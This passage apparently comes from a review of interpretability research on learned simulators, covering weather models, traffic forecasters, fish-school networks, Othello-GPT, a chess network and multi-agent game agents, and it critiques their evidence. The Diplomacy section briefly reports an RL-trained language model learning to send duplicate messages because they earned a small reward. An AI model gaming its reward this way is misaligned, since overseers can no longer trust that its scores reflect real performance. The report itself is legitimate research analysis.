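Aurora is a transformer that also forecasts the weather. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) studied the smallest grid of activations in the middle of a small version of the model. They summarised the activations over the United States for each day of 2005 and looked for the directions in which these summaries vary most. The main direction accounts for 24 per cent of the variance and separates summer from winter. The 17 stormy days they compared with 30 calm ones overlapped with the calm days and formed no distinct cluster.

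Neither result is surprising, because summer and winter differ over the whole country, while a storm covers a small part of it and largely disappears in a regional average. Aurora also receives the time as an input, and the same analysis of raw temperatures would almost certainly separate the seasons. The study didn't make this comparison, so it doesn't show that Aurora's activations are any more seasonal than the weather. It also had only 17 stormy days, which is too few to rule out a storm direction.

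In a second experiment, they traced Aurora's activations over Europe during the Great Storm of 1987 back to the inputs that contributed most, which lay around the storm's centre and fronts. Hiding the top 1 per cent of these inputs changed the forecast pressure over Europe 3.3 times as much as hiding random points. But the researchers chose points from the whole North Atlantic region, so many of the random ones presumably lay outside Europe, where they would have less influence. Hiding a compact patch of equal size elsewhere in Europe would be a fairer comparison. They also conclude that Aurora doesn't rely on shortcuts based on fixed geography, although on an ordinary winter day the same method identified features such as the terrain of Scandinavia.

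### Why almost everything correlates in weather data

Weather has two advantages for this kind of research. Researchers can check a feature against independent records of storms and other events. Every activation also corresponds to a location, so they can map a feature and view it beside an ordinary weather chart. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) presents software for exploring activations in this way.

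Maps of a feature's activity can also look like stronger evidence than they are. MacMillan and Ouellette show that the average activity of their cyclone feature over three years resembles a map of where cyclones occur, but a feature for warm tropical sea would produce a rather similar map. The cyclone feature also follows individual storms for days, which is much better evidence that it represents cyclones.

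Season, latitude and time of day affect nearly every variable, so two features can be correlated even if neither influences the other. If both consist of the same yearly cycle plus unrelated noise, and the cycle accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in each, their correlation is 0.9. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) reports correlations of about this size in a weather transformer called SONNY. One early feature has a correlation of 0.90 with a later feature for European heatwaves, and another early feature has a correlation of −0.90. Cheon interprets them as a circuit in which the first excites the heatwave feature and the second inhibits it. But the data cover all seasons, and the first feature is active over most of Eurasia and stronger on hot days, so a shared summer cycle could produce the whole pattern.

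Cheon also added the heatwave feature's direction to the activations when the model was run on a real heatwave from June 2019, which raised the forecast temperature in Europe by an average of 1.4 degrees. This shows that the direction affects the temperature the model predicts, but it doesn't support the circuit, because the edit involves neither of the early features. The edit also comes at the last full-width block, close to the output, like the edits to Walrus.

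Gu and Last deal with part of this problem when they label features. They compare how well a feature matches a physical quantity before and after rotating the feature's map to other longitudes. Rotation doesn't change latitude or date, so a feature that only follows latitude or season matches about as well afterward and gets no label. The test is less effective for time of day and geography, because rotation moves an afternoon feature into the night and a desert feature over the sea. This lowers the rotated scores and makes the original match look more meaningful than it is. Comparing the same place, date and hour in different years would control for all four factors.

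### What the inputs already contain

The boundary between land and sea is the most extreme case of a feature that repeats the input. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, found that a linear probe can tell land from sea with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the encoder receives a map of land and sea as input. Their probes for extreme heat and unstable air are only slightly more informative, because temperature and humidity are inputs too.

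Position and time alone can also account for much of a forecast. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) skipped all 16 of GraphCast's message-passing layers and sent the encoder's output to the decoder through a fitted linear map. The predicted changes in surface temperature still had a correlation of 0.94 with the full model's. In Aurora and a third model, the correlation was about 0.45. The researchers suggest that GraphCast does better because its inputs include incoming sunlight, which largely determines the daily cycle. A surface-temperature feature in GraphCast may therefore depend little on the layers that exchange information about the weather.

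Cyclones are a less clear case. Lam and colleagues locate them in forecasts with a conventional algorithm that uses pressure, height and wind, so the inputs contain everything needed to find a storm. But the algorithm needs several variables and some comparison between neighbouring points, whereas the GraphCast feature identifies storms from the activation of one node. That may be a real achievement, but nobody seems to have tested a simple threshold on vorticity or pressure against the same storm records. The feature can't match the pressure pattern better than the input does, because its correlation of 0.64 is with sea-level pressure relative to normal, and the model's own pressure input, adjusted in the same way, would have a correlation of 1.

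Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders at each of the 16 layers and chose the feature from each that best matched the storms' current positions. They then compared that feature's activity with the storms' positions six hours later. Up to layer 7, the features matched the present at least as well as the future. From layer 8 onwards they matched the future better, even though they had been chosen for matching the present. This shift is harder to explain by copying. It also occurred for the pressure pattern, one layer later, and it fits the results of Beylich and colleagues, whose decoded forecasts improve with nearly every layer.

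A cyclone typically moves about 120 kilometres in six hours, slightly more than the distance between two nodes. Since many tropical cyclones drift west, a feature that always sat slightly west of the storm would also match the storm's future position better than its current one. Storms that turn back towards the east would show whether the feature represents the future position or is just offset to the west. An edit could then test whether GraphCast uses the feature to place the storm. If it does, moving the feature's activity one node north at a late layer should move the forecast storm north by about 110 kilometres.

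## Speed and direction inside models that forecast road traffic

The equations traffic engineers use for driver behaviour are only approximate, so forecasting models usually learn from recordings instead. A forecasting network typically receives the recent paths of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, along with a map and the state of the traffic lights, and predicts where these road users will go over the next few seconds. A car at a junction may turn or go straight on, so one prediction isn't enough. The five models in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) each output six possible paths per road user, with a confidence score for each.

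*Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) provides the most detailed look inside networks that forecast road traffic. It shows that linear probes can read a road user's speed and direction from the activations, and that steering vectors can raise or lower the forecast speed. But speed and direction are mostly properties of one road user. The harder part of traffic is how people respond to each other, and very little work has studied how networks represent that.

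### Sorting motion into classes

Taş and Wagner studied three transformers called Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, all with activations of 128 numbers. The recordings came from two collections, Argoverse 2, with 5 seconds of past motion, and Waymo Open Motion, with 1.1 seconds. The researchers sorted the motion into classes so that each class had a name:

| Property | Classes |
|---|---|
| Speed | backwards, low (below 25 km/h), moderate (25 to 50), high (above 50) |
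| Direction | stationary, straight (turning by less than 15° in total), left, right |
| Acceleration | decelerating, constant, accelerating |
| Type | vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist |

Acceleration is classified by the ratio of the distance a road user covered to the distance it would have covered at its initial speed. A ratio below 0.9 counts as decelerating and one above 1.1 as accelerating. A car that starts at 10 metres per second and covers 13 metres in 1.1 seconds has a ratio of 1.18, so it counts as accelerating.

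The labels for Argoverse 2 look unreliable because 24 per cent of the examples are in the backwards class, and real traffic doesn't contain that much reversing. About half the examples are stationary, and small measurement errors can make a parked car appear to roll backwards.

### Readable classes and neural collapse

On recordings of the same length, a linear probe on RedMotion identified the speed class with an accuracy of 0.945 for Waymo and 0.753 for Argoverse 2. Always guessing low speed, the most common class, would score roughly 0.62 and 0.53. But the networks receive speed and acceleration as inputs, and the study has no untrained network for comparison, so it's unclear how much the networks' training contributes to the probe's accuracy.

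Taş and Wagner interpret high probe accuracy as a sign of *neural collapse*. In networks trained to classify images, the activations for each class often gather around a single point late in training, and these points end up equally far apart. One measure of collapse compares the spread within two classes to the distance between their centres:

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Here σ² is the variance within a class and μ is the class's centre, so complete collapse gives 0. RedMotion scored 0.95 on Waymo and 2.46 on Argoverse 2. Even at 0.95, there is little collapse, because a typical activation is about as far from its own class's centre as that centre is from another class's centre.

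The classes can still be easy to separate, because the spread is divided among 128 dimensions. If the spread were equal in all directions, the standard deviation on Waymo would be only 0.29 in each, while the centres are about 3.4 apart. A probe can therefore be highly accurate without collapse. Complete collapse would also be bad for forecasting, because cars at 25 and 50 km/h are both in the moderate class, but after 8 seconds the faster one is 56 metres further along.

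### Steering one road user

Taş and Wagner built steering vectors, which they call control vectors, by pairing examples from opposing classes, such as low and high speed or left and right turns. They subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and used principal component analysis to reduce the differences to a single vector. They added this vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the road user's activations at every past time step. In one Argoverse 2 scene, the acceleration vector made a car brake hard at a strength of −20 and speed up moderately at 100. In a Waymo scene, a car made to go faster also took a different route, which still followed the lanes.

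The Walrus edit came after the model's last block, but this one comes early, before the network combines the road user's motion with the map. The rest of the network therefore processes the change, which explains how the route could adapt. However, an edit so close to the input may have much the same effect as changing the car's recorded past. To test this, one could give the network a past in which the car moves faster and see whether the forecast changes in the same way.

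Three of the four control vectors also point in similar directions, so the set is closer to two distinct controls than four. The speed vector is only 11.5° from the acceleration vector and 10.9° from the vector that leads from pedestrian to vehicle, whereas unrelated directions in 128 dimensions would be close to 90° apart. Taş and Wagner expected the similarity, since all three vectors lead towards faster motion.

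The direction vector, which points from left to right, is 122.6° from the speed vector. The cosine between them is therefore negative (−0.54), so steering right should also slow a car down and steering left should speed it up. In the published example, a strong push to the right makes a left-turning car stop, and a push to the left makes it accelerate. The suggested explanation there is that the right push cancels the turn and that drivers normally accelerate out of a bend. The overlap between the vectors explains both effects more simply, provided the angle is similar in the model used for that example.

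The speed vector may partly represent the type of road user. Nearly all pedestrians fall in the low-speed class, so comparing low with high speeds also partly compares pedestrians with vehicles. Comparing moderate with high speeds instead, which leaves out almost all pedestrians, lowered the correlation between steering strength and speed change from 0.993 to 0.355. If speed lay along one straight direction, both comparisons should have revealed it. Fitting the vector on cars alone would show how much of the effect is due to speed.

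### Why a sparse autoencoder made the response more linear

Ideally, doubling the steering strength would double the change in speed. To get closer to this, Taş and Wagner encoded the two groups' activations with a sparse autoencoder, computed the vector from the differences in feature activity, and decoded it into an ordinary steering vector. They measured linearity for speed changes of up to 50 per cent in either direction. The straightness index, a measure of linearity, is the distance between the ends of the response curve divided by its length.

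| Source of the speed vector | Correlation | R² | Straightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 128 features | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 16 features | 0.982 | 0.770 | 0.958 |
| Koopman autoencoder | 0.991 | −0.057 | 1.000 |

The researchers attribute this to sparse features being more distinct. Fast and slow road users also differ in other ways, and later layers may respond unevenly to those differences. An encoder that sets weak features to zero could remove some of these differences and leave a cleaner speed direction.

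That may be right, but the improvement is small. A straight line leaves 2.4 per cent of the variance unexplained for the original vector and 1.4 per cent for the best sparse one in the table. The Koopman autoencoder, which learns how activations change over time and has no sparsity penalty, is almost as good by correlation and better by straightness. Its R² is very poor only because its vector needs strengths about a hundred times smaller. R² here evidently measures whether a strength of −50 reduces speed by 50 per cent, so rescaling the vector would fix the score.

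Steering worked much less well on Argoverse 2. The correlation was 0.877, and no steering strength reduced the forecast speed by more than 3 per cent. Taş and Wagner attribute this to the lower probe accuracy there, although comparing two datasets can't establish the cause.

They also tested whether steering could adapt a model to slower traffic. They took the first half of each real future path in the Waymo data and stretched it over the full 8 seconds, which halved the speed. RedMotion's average error on these altered paths, counting only the best of its six forecasts, was 3.27 metres. Steering at a strength of −50 reduced it to 1.17 metres. This shows that the vector slows the forecasts in a sensible way. However, the network didn't detect the slower traffic, since the researchers chose the strength knowing how they had changed the speeds. Stretching the original forecasts in the same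 way might have worked just as well.

### How much other road users matter

The study can't show whether a network represents yielding. The part of RedMotion that the researchers probed and steered processes only one road user's past. It may represent that a car is slowing down, but it has no access to information about a cyclist the car is slowing down for. One published example applies control vectors to every road user at once and shows consistent motion, but if they are all steered the same way, there is no way to tell whether any of them is reacting to another.

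Most evidence that forecasts depend on other road users comes from changing the models' inputs. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) removed surrounding road users from the scenes given to five models. The average error rose by 24 to 28 per cent in the three models trained on Waymo data and by 6 to 8 per cent in the two trained on nuScenes data.

Jost and colleagues measured how much each neighbour helps using Shapley values, which average the change in error from adding that neighbour over all possible combinations of the others. Many neighbours made forecasts worse, and keeping only the helpful ones reduced the error in all five models. Some of this improvement would occur even if every neighbour's effect were random, because the researchers used the true outcome to decide which neighbours to keep.

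More worryingly, five copies of one model, trained from different random starts, agreed only slightly more than chance would predict about which neighbours help. An account of interaction in one copy might therefore not apply to another. In MTR, one of the Waymo models, neighbours that people had labelled as relevant were only slightly more likely than others to help. Yet removing the relevant neighbours changed MTR's error by 62 per cent, while removing the rest changed it by 13 per cent. These results are compatible if relevant neighbours have large effects that improve some forecasts and worsen others.

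*TPK* (2025) compares HPTR's attention with a rule for which road users should matter, and finds that larger differences coincide with wrong forecasts. These differences could serve as a warning, but the correlation doesn't show what information the model passes between two cars.

Two recent studies examine networks that plan a path for their own car, so these networks are closer to policies than to forecasters. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found sparse-autoencoder features that are active when there is a car ahead. Setting these features to their average values changed the planner's scores for possible paths. The features influenced the collision scores more for paths likely to hit the car ahead, as one would expect if the planner uses them to avoid that car.

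In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) edited camera images to add pedestrians, stop signs or red lights. They compared how strongly each feature responded to the edit with how much amplifying that feature made the car brake. The correlation was 0.17, and the two had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. So a feature that responds to a pedestrian often doesn't make the planner brake.

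### Patching one car and measuring another

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that patches one road user's activation and measures the change in another's forecast, though it would be fairly simple to run. Suppose car B is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car A, which is 40 metres away, and B needs 5 seconds to clear the junction. At 10 metres per second, A arrives in 4 seconds, so B should wait, but at 5 metres per second A arrives in 8 seconds, so B can go.

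A researcher would run the network on both scenes, keeping B's past the same. Suppose the network predicts that B will wait with a confidence of 0.9 when A is fast and 0.2 when A is slow. The researcher then copies A's activation from the slow scene into the fast one. If B's forecast depends on what the network represents about A, the confidence should fall towards 0.2. Patching only the component along a speed probe would test whether A's speed is the reason for the drop. As a control, the same patch on a car that has already passed the junction should have little effect.

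The effect of patching depends on the layer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies a vision transformer that counts objects, patching in the token for an extra object raised the count only in the early layers. By a later layer of a traffic model, information about road user A may already have moved into road user B's activation. Patching A there would not change B's forecast, even though the network had used information about A to make it. In a model that encodes the scene separately around each road user, the patch also has to go into the copy of A used for B's forecast.

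This experiment would show what the network does, but not whether real drivers behave that way, because a recording never shows what B would have done if A had been slower. Crowd simulations can show this kind of effect for pedestrians. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) removes one pedestrian from a simulation, runs it again and records how another's path changes. Some effects are indirect, as when one person makes a second step aside and the second gets in the way of a third. A patching experiment on a network trained on these crowds could check for both direct and indirect effects.

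### Fish schools and networks designed to be readable

Researchers who study animal groups have mostly avoided the problem by designing networks whose interactions are easy to read. Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019), in *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, filmed groups of 60 to 100 young fish and trained a network to predict whether a given fish would turn right or left after one second. It computes

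z = (W₁Π₁ + W₂Π₂ + … + WₙΠₙ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)

where Πᵢ is the push to the right or left from neighbour i, Wᵢ is the weight of that neighbour, and the probability of a right turn is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose one neighbour has a push of 2 and a weight of 3, and another has a push of −1 and a weight of 1. Then z is 1.25, and the probability of a right turn is 0.78. If the first neighbour's weight drops to 1, the probability falls to 0.62.

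Small neural networks compute Π and W from only a few variables, such as the neighbour's position and speed, so the researchers could plot both functions. A fish gives more weight to neighbours that are close or fast and less to those behind it. It tends to align with fast neighbours, while slow ones attract or repel it depending on their distance. In simulated groups with known rules, the method recovered the zones of repulsion, alignment and attraction, and the average number of neighbours each animal responded to.

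For turns of 20 to 160 degrees, the network was right about 85 per cent of the time, almost as often as a less restricted network (85.6 per cent). A model that used only the fish's own motion reached 60 per cent. Not all of the improvement over that model comes from interaction, because a network trained with neighbours from other moments in the video still scored 70.3 per cent. The neighbours' positions probably reveal where the tank wall is, since no fish can be on the other side of it. Heras and colleagues suspect that the wall also explains an odd pattern in their plots, where fish seem to turn the opposite way to neighbours far behind them.

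The restrictions make the account easy to trust, as they did for the graph networks whose messages had to be forces. The two functions are the whole network, so plotting them shows what it computes, although the fish may use a different rule. *A study of transfer of information in animal collectives* (Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues, 2023) used a similar model to study untrained fish following trained ones towards a light, and again found that fast neighbours in front carry more weight. *Learning the rules of collective cell migration using deep attention networks* applies the approach to moving cells, and *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (2025) builds explicit interaction patterns into a transformer that predicts pedestrians' paths.

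## What has been found inside players of games and teams of agents

Unlike drivers and fish, players of board games must follow exact rules, so a researcher who edits a game-playing network can often work out exactly how its output should change. The clearest result so far is that Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves alone, tracks the whole board. A strong chess network shows signs of looking ahead, though it sometimes discards the move that look-ahead favours. Researchers know much less about teams of networks that learn to act together, partly because an edit to one agent changes what the others do next.

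### A board recovered from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the network was never given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves and left out every training game that began with it.

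Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 per cent they got wrong on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with two layers got 1.7 per cent wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't computing the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

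### Why "mine" and "theirs" are easier to read than "black" and "white"

That conclusion depended on how the discs were labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75 per cent with black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures, with accuracy rising from 90.8 per cent at the first layer to 99.5 per cent.

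The reason is simple arithmetic. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. The disc's colour, with 1 for black, is then

c = m × p

If all four combinations of m and p are equally common, the colour c is uncorrelated with either of them. A linear probe with perfect access to both m and p could only guess the colour, whereas a nonlinear probe can multiply them to calculate it.

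The 75 per cent is about what a probe would score if it identified all the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc. Empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Always answering "empty" is right about 53 per cent of the time, so guessing the colours of the remaining discs would bring the score to 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 76 per cent.

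The choice of coordinates can make a probe's results misleading in any system. Here, the better choice is to label discs as "mine" and "theirs", which also suits the task. The rule for a legal move is then the same for both players, so the network needs only one version of it.

Some of the 99.6 per cent is still easy to get. The accuracy of about 35 per cent that Nanda and colleagues give for an untrained network is too low to be a sensible baseline, since always answering "empty" does better. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline: the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. A predictor can reach this baseline by recording who played on each square, so only accuracy above it is evidence that a network computes the captures. By this standard too, the case for an internal board is strongest when the labels are relative to the player.

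### Editing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board. They adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

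Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

This is much stronger evidence than most of the steering experiments on fluids and traffic provide, because each edit has one correct result. Pushing the network towards a familiar position wouldn't produce the right moves for an impossible board. The researchers had to edit several layers in a row because later layers partly restored the original square using information from earlier moves.

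How Othello-GPT computes the state of the board is only partly known. Nanda and colleagues found that it identifies empty squares using attention heads in the first layer, which copy forward information about the moves already made. A probe for empty squares is 76.8 per cent accurate before that step and 98.9 per cent after it. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the network representing discs as "mine" or "theirs". A direction in the network's activations also represents which discs were captured on the latest move. But a network with eight layers can't replay up to 60 moves one at a time, and Nanda and colleagues don't explain how it correctly computes the final ownership of every disc.

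From about move 30, the network often has the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the account in which it first works out the board and then reads off the moves also fails here. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a simpler method that works when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Editing the network's representation of the board still changes its predictions correctly in these positions, with only 0.11 errors, so it may use both methods.

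Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned similar board features. However, according to the title of a 2024 research report on the Alignment Forum, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. The 180 are presumably three states for each of the 60 playable squares. If so, the autoencoders missed 95 per cent of what a linear probe reads almost perfectly, which is a warning for anyone using them on simulators where nobody knows what the features should be. More recent studies also examine the game's rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for rule-following neurons, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) deals with rule violations.

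### Signs of look-ahead in a chess network

Othello-GPT tracks the current board, but playing chess well also requires considering future moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single pass.

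They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activation at h4 should affect its choice of move before any piece has moved there.

The researchers tested this by activation patching. They made one small change to the position that affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the first move's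 square and the altered one, averaged 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, much more than blocking the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

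The best evidence that the network works through the moves comes from heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece. When the third move is a rook move, blocking the information that leaves its destination square through the "rook heads" often has a large effect, while blocking the heads for other pieces has little. This suggests that the network computes what the rook would do once it got there. Sensitivity to h4 is weaker evidence, because it could also come from recognising the sacrifice on g6 as a familiar pattern that involves h4, as an experienced player might.

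The finding covers only some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved. When all three moves go to different squares, patching any single head has little effect. Cruz also found signs that the network represents the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe for the seventh is weak. In 609 puzzles chosen for their alternative lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which is closer to search than following a single line would be.

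Neither study found that the square of the opponent's reply matters much by itself. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Given the second possibility, a better experiment would be to choose positions in which a tempting move fails because of a single good reply, then patch away the information about that reply. A network that considers the reply should then become more likely to play the tempting move.

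### When look-ahead doesn't decide the move

A network's output may not follow an algorithm found inside it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens to connect each layer of Leela to the part that normally chooses the final move. This shows which move the network would play if the remaining layers added nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer picks the right move but the full network plays a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

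Earlier layers could sometimes be right by luck, because they tend to favour captures and checks, and 77 per cent of the correct moves in these puzzles are checks. However, the patching and probing experiments gave much the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and 63 per cent of the answers were still right just before the final feed-forward layer. The network usually replaced the correct moves with quieter ones.

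Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to a learned preference for safe play. Steering the network away from safety recovered 71.7 per cent of them. Since the correct move in most of these puzzles is a sacrifice, steering towards aggression was likely to help. The figure would be more informative with a count of the good quiet moves that the same steering spoils. Still, anyone who described Leela only as looking ahead and playing the best line would predict the wrong move in thousands of these positions.

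### Policies that act through named concepts

In both board games, researchers studied one network at a time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several policies learn together by trial and error, usually from rewards that depend on what all of them do. A team can score well because its members coordinate or because one member does all the work, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

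Grupen and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, addressed this by changing the design of the policy. Their concept bottleneck policy works in two stages:

c = g(o), a = π(c)

The first stage turns an agent's observation into estimates of named concepts, such as where a teammate is. The second stage chooses the action from those estimates. Training rewards good play and penalises wrong estimates. Because the action depends only on these estimates, a researcher can overwrite one and see how the team's reward changes.

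Suppose two cooks earn 20 points together. If the reward falls to 8 when one cook is given a false position for the other, the first cook's actions must depend on the other's position. If it stays at 20, the first cook is probably working independently. Grupen and colleagues report that such tests reliably detected learned coordination, even in environments that didn't require it. The tests also identified "lazy" agents that leave the work to others. The policies they tested performed as well as ordinary ones.

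A fall in reward doesn't always mean the cooks are cooperating, because one cook might use the other's position only to avoid bumping into them. The false position might also contradict the other concepts, for example by putting the second cook inside a wall, and so confuse the policy in a way that normal play never would. As with the graph networks whose messages had to be forces, an ordinary network may work differently.

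### A proposal for ordinary teams

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue for studying ordinary policies after training rather than designing policies with built-in concepts. They say such designs are hard to scale and can miss behaviour that emerges only when agents interact.

They suggest that sparse autoencoders might help identify which agents play similar roles. Interventions such as activation patching could show what agents take from each other's learned messages, which don't use words. Steering vectors might make the members of a swarm more cooperative or spread them across different goals. Circuit analysis could separate the parts of a network that choose actions from those that estimate future reward.

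The paper contains no experiments and describes these directions as speculative. Few, if any, published studies appear to have pursued them with teams that don't use language.

### One patch, two effects

Patching a member of a team raises a problem that Othello-GPT doesn't have. Once an agent acts differently, the others see something different and respond, and the first agent then responds to them. A patch therefore has an immediate effect on the agent's action and a total effect on the outcome G, such as the team's reward:

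immediate effect = a(patched) − a(original), for the same observation

total effect = G(game continued after the patch) − G(original game)

Suppose two agents, A and B, each control a pump filling the same tank. Both start at 5 litres a minute. From then on, A copies B's previous output, while B tries to bring the total to 10 by pumping 10 minus A's previous output. If nothing interferes, both stay at 5 and together deliver 30 litres in three minutes.

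Now suppose a patch to A's network raises A's output to 9 in the first minute only. The table gives the outputs of A and B, in that order.

| Minute | No patch | Patch, with B's original outputs replayed | Patch, with B free to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 1 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Total litres | 30 | 34 | 26 |

The immediate effect is +4 litres, but the total effect is −4 because B cuts its output to 1 in the second minute to make up for A's extra water, and A copies that low output in the third. Replaying B's original outputs removes both reactions and leaves a gain of 4 litres.

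If the patch stays on for all three minutes, A pumps 9 litres each minute and B pumps 5, 1 and 1. The total is 34 litres, so even the sign of the total effect depends on how long the patch lasts. It also depends on how B responds. If B always pumped 5 litres, the one-minute patch would add 4 litres, although nothing inside A had changed.

To understand A's network, a researcher should therefore start with the immediate effect. The total effect is the one to use for predicting the team's behaviour, but it describes A and B together. Replaying B's recorded actions helps connect the two effects. Most policies choose actions partly at random, so the patched and original games should use the same random numbers, and the comparison needs many games.

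*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studies pairs of language-model agents playing simple games for ten rounds, with a choice of two actions in each round. The rate at which agents switched actions fell from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent when they could exchange a short message before each round. For one model, Granite, it fell by 73.5 percentage points. But when the researchers replayed recorded games and deleted only the current message, Granite's expected switching barely changed.

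The two figures show that a test on fixed histories can miss nearly all of a large effect. They don't isolate the effect of feedback, because the replayed games still contained the results of earlier messages.

Lorè and colleagues also edited activations during the games. They built a steering vector from messages about mutual benefit and messages about self-interest, and removed that direction whenever the agent chose an action. At layer 22 of 28 in a Qwen model, this raised switching from 6 to 70 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They didn't try removing a random direction during play, so it's unclear how specific the effect is. The two kinds of message also recommend different actions, so the direction may represent the action more than any attitude to cooperation.

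### Reading the players' words in Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3, a model with 235 billion parameters, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. They then gave transcripts of the games to a different model, from Google's Gemma family, and used an existing sparse autoencoder to label the text. Because they didn't apply the autoencoder to Qwen3's activations, the features describe what the players wrote, as the Gemma model represents it, and not how the players chose their moves. The study therefore isn't the experiment that Poupart and colleagues called for, which would apply sparse autoencoders to the trained agents themselves.

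One group of features showed that the agent increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon during training. Others showed that it had learned to send duplicate messages, which earned a small reward, and had begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The researchers also compared a successful training run with a failed one. A feature for correctly ending a phase of the game distinguished the two runs from the sixth training step, three steps before their rewards diverged.

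Yan and colleagues also tested whether the features helped people by asking 32 volunteers to judge which of two passages came from later in training, with and without a description of what had changed. Some descriptions helped a lot, such as one about dividing the map into spheres of influence, which raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. Others made the volunteers less accurate, including one about switching to foreign languages, which lowered accuracy by 28 points.

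The closest thing to a causal test added ten of the discovered behaviours to an untrained agent's instructions. The agent's average score rose from 38.2 to 43.65, which the paper reports as statistically significant (t = 2.91, p = 0.006). That t value fits 20 games per group, but the paper describes only ten. With ten per group, and taking the reported spreads as standard deviations, t would be 2.06 and p slightly above 0.05. The experiment changes what the agent is told, so it can show that a behaviour is useful but not which internal features produce it. Identifying those features would require editing Qwen3's activations during a game and measuring both its next order and how the other six powers respond.

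## What a faithful account of a learned simulator must show

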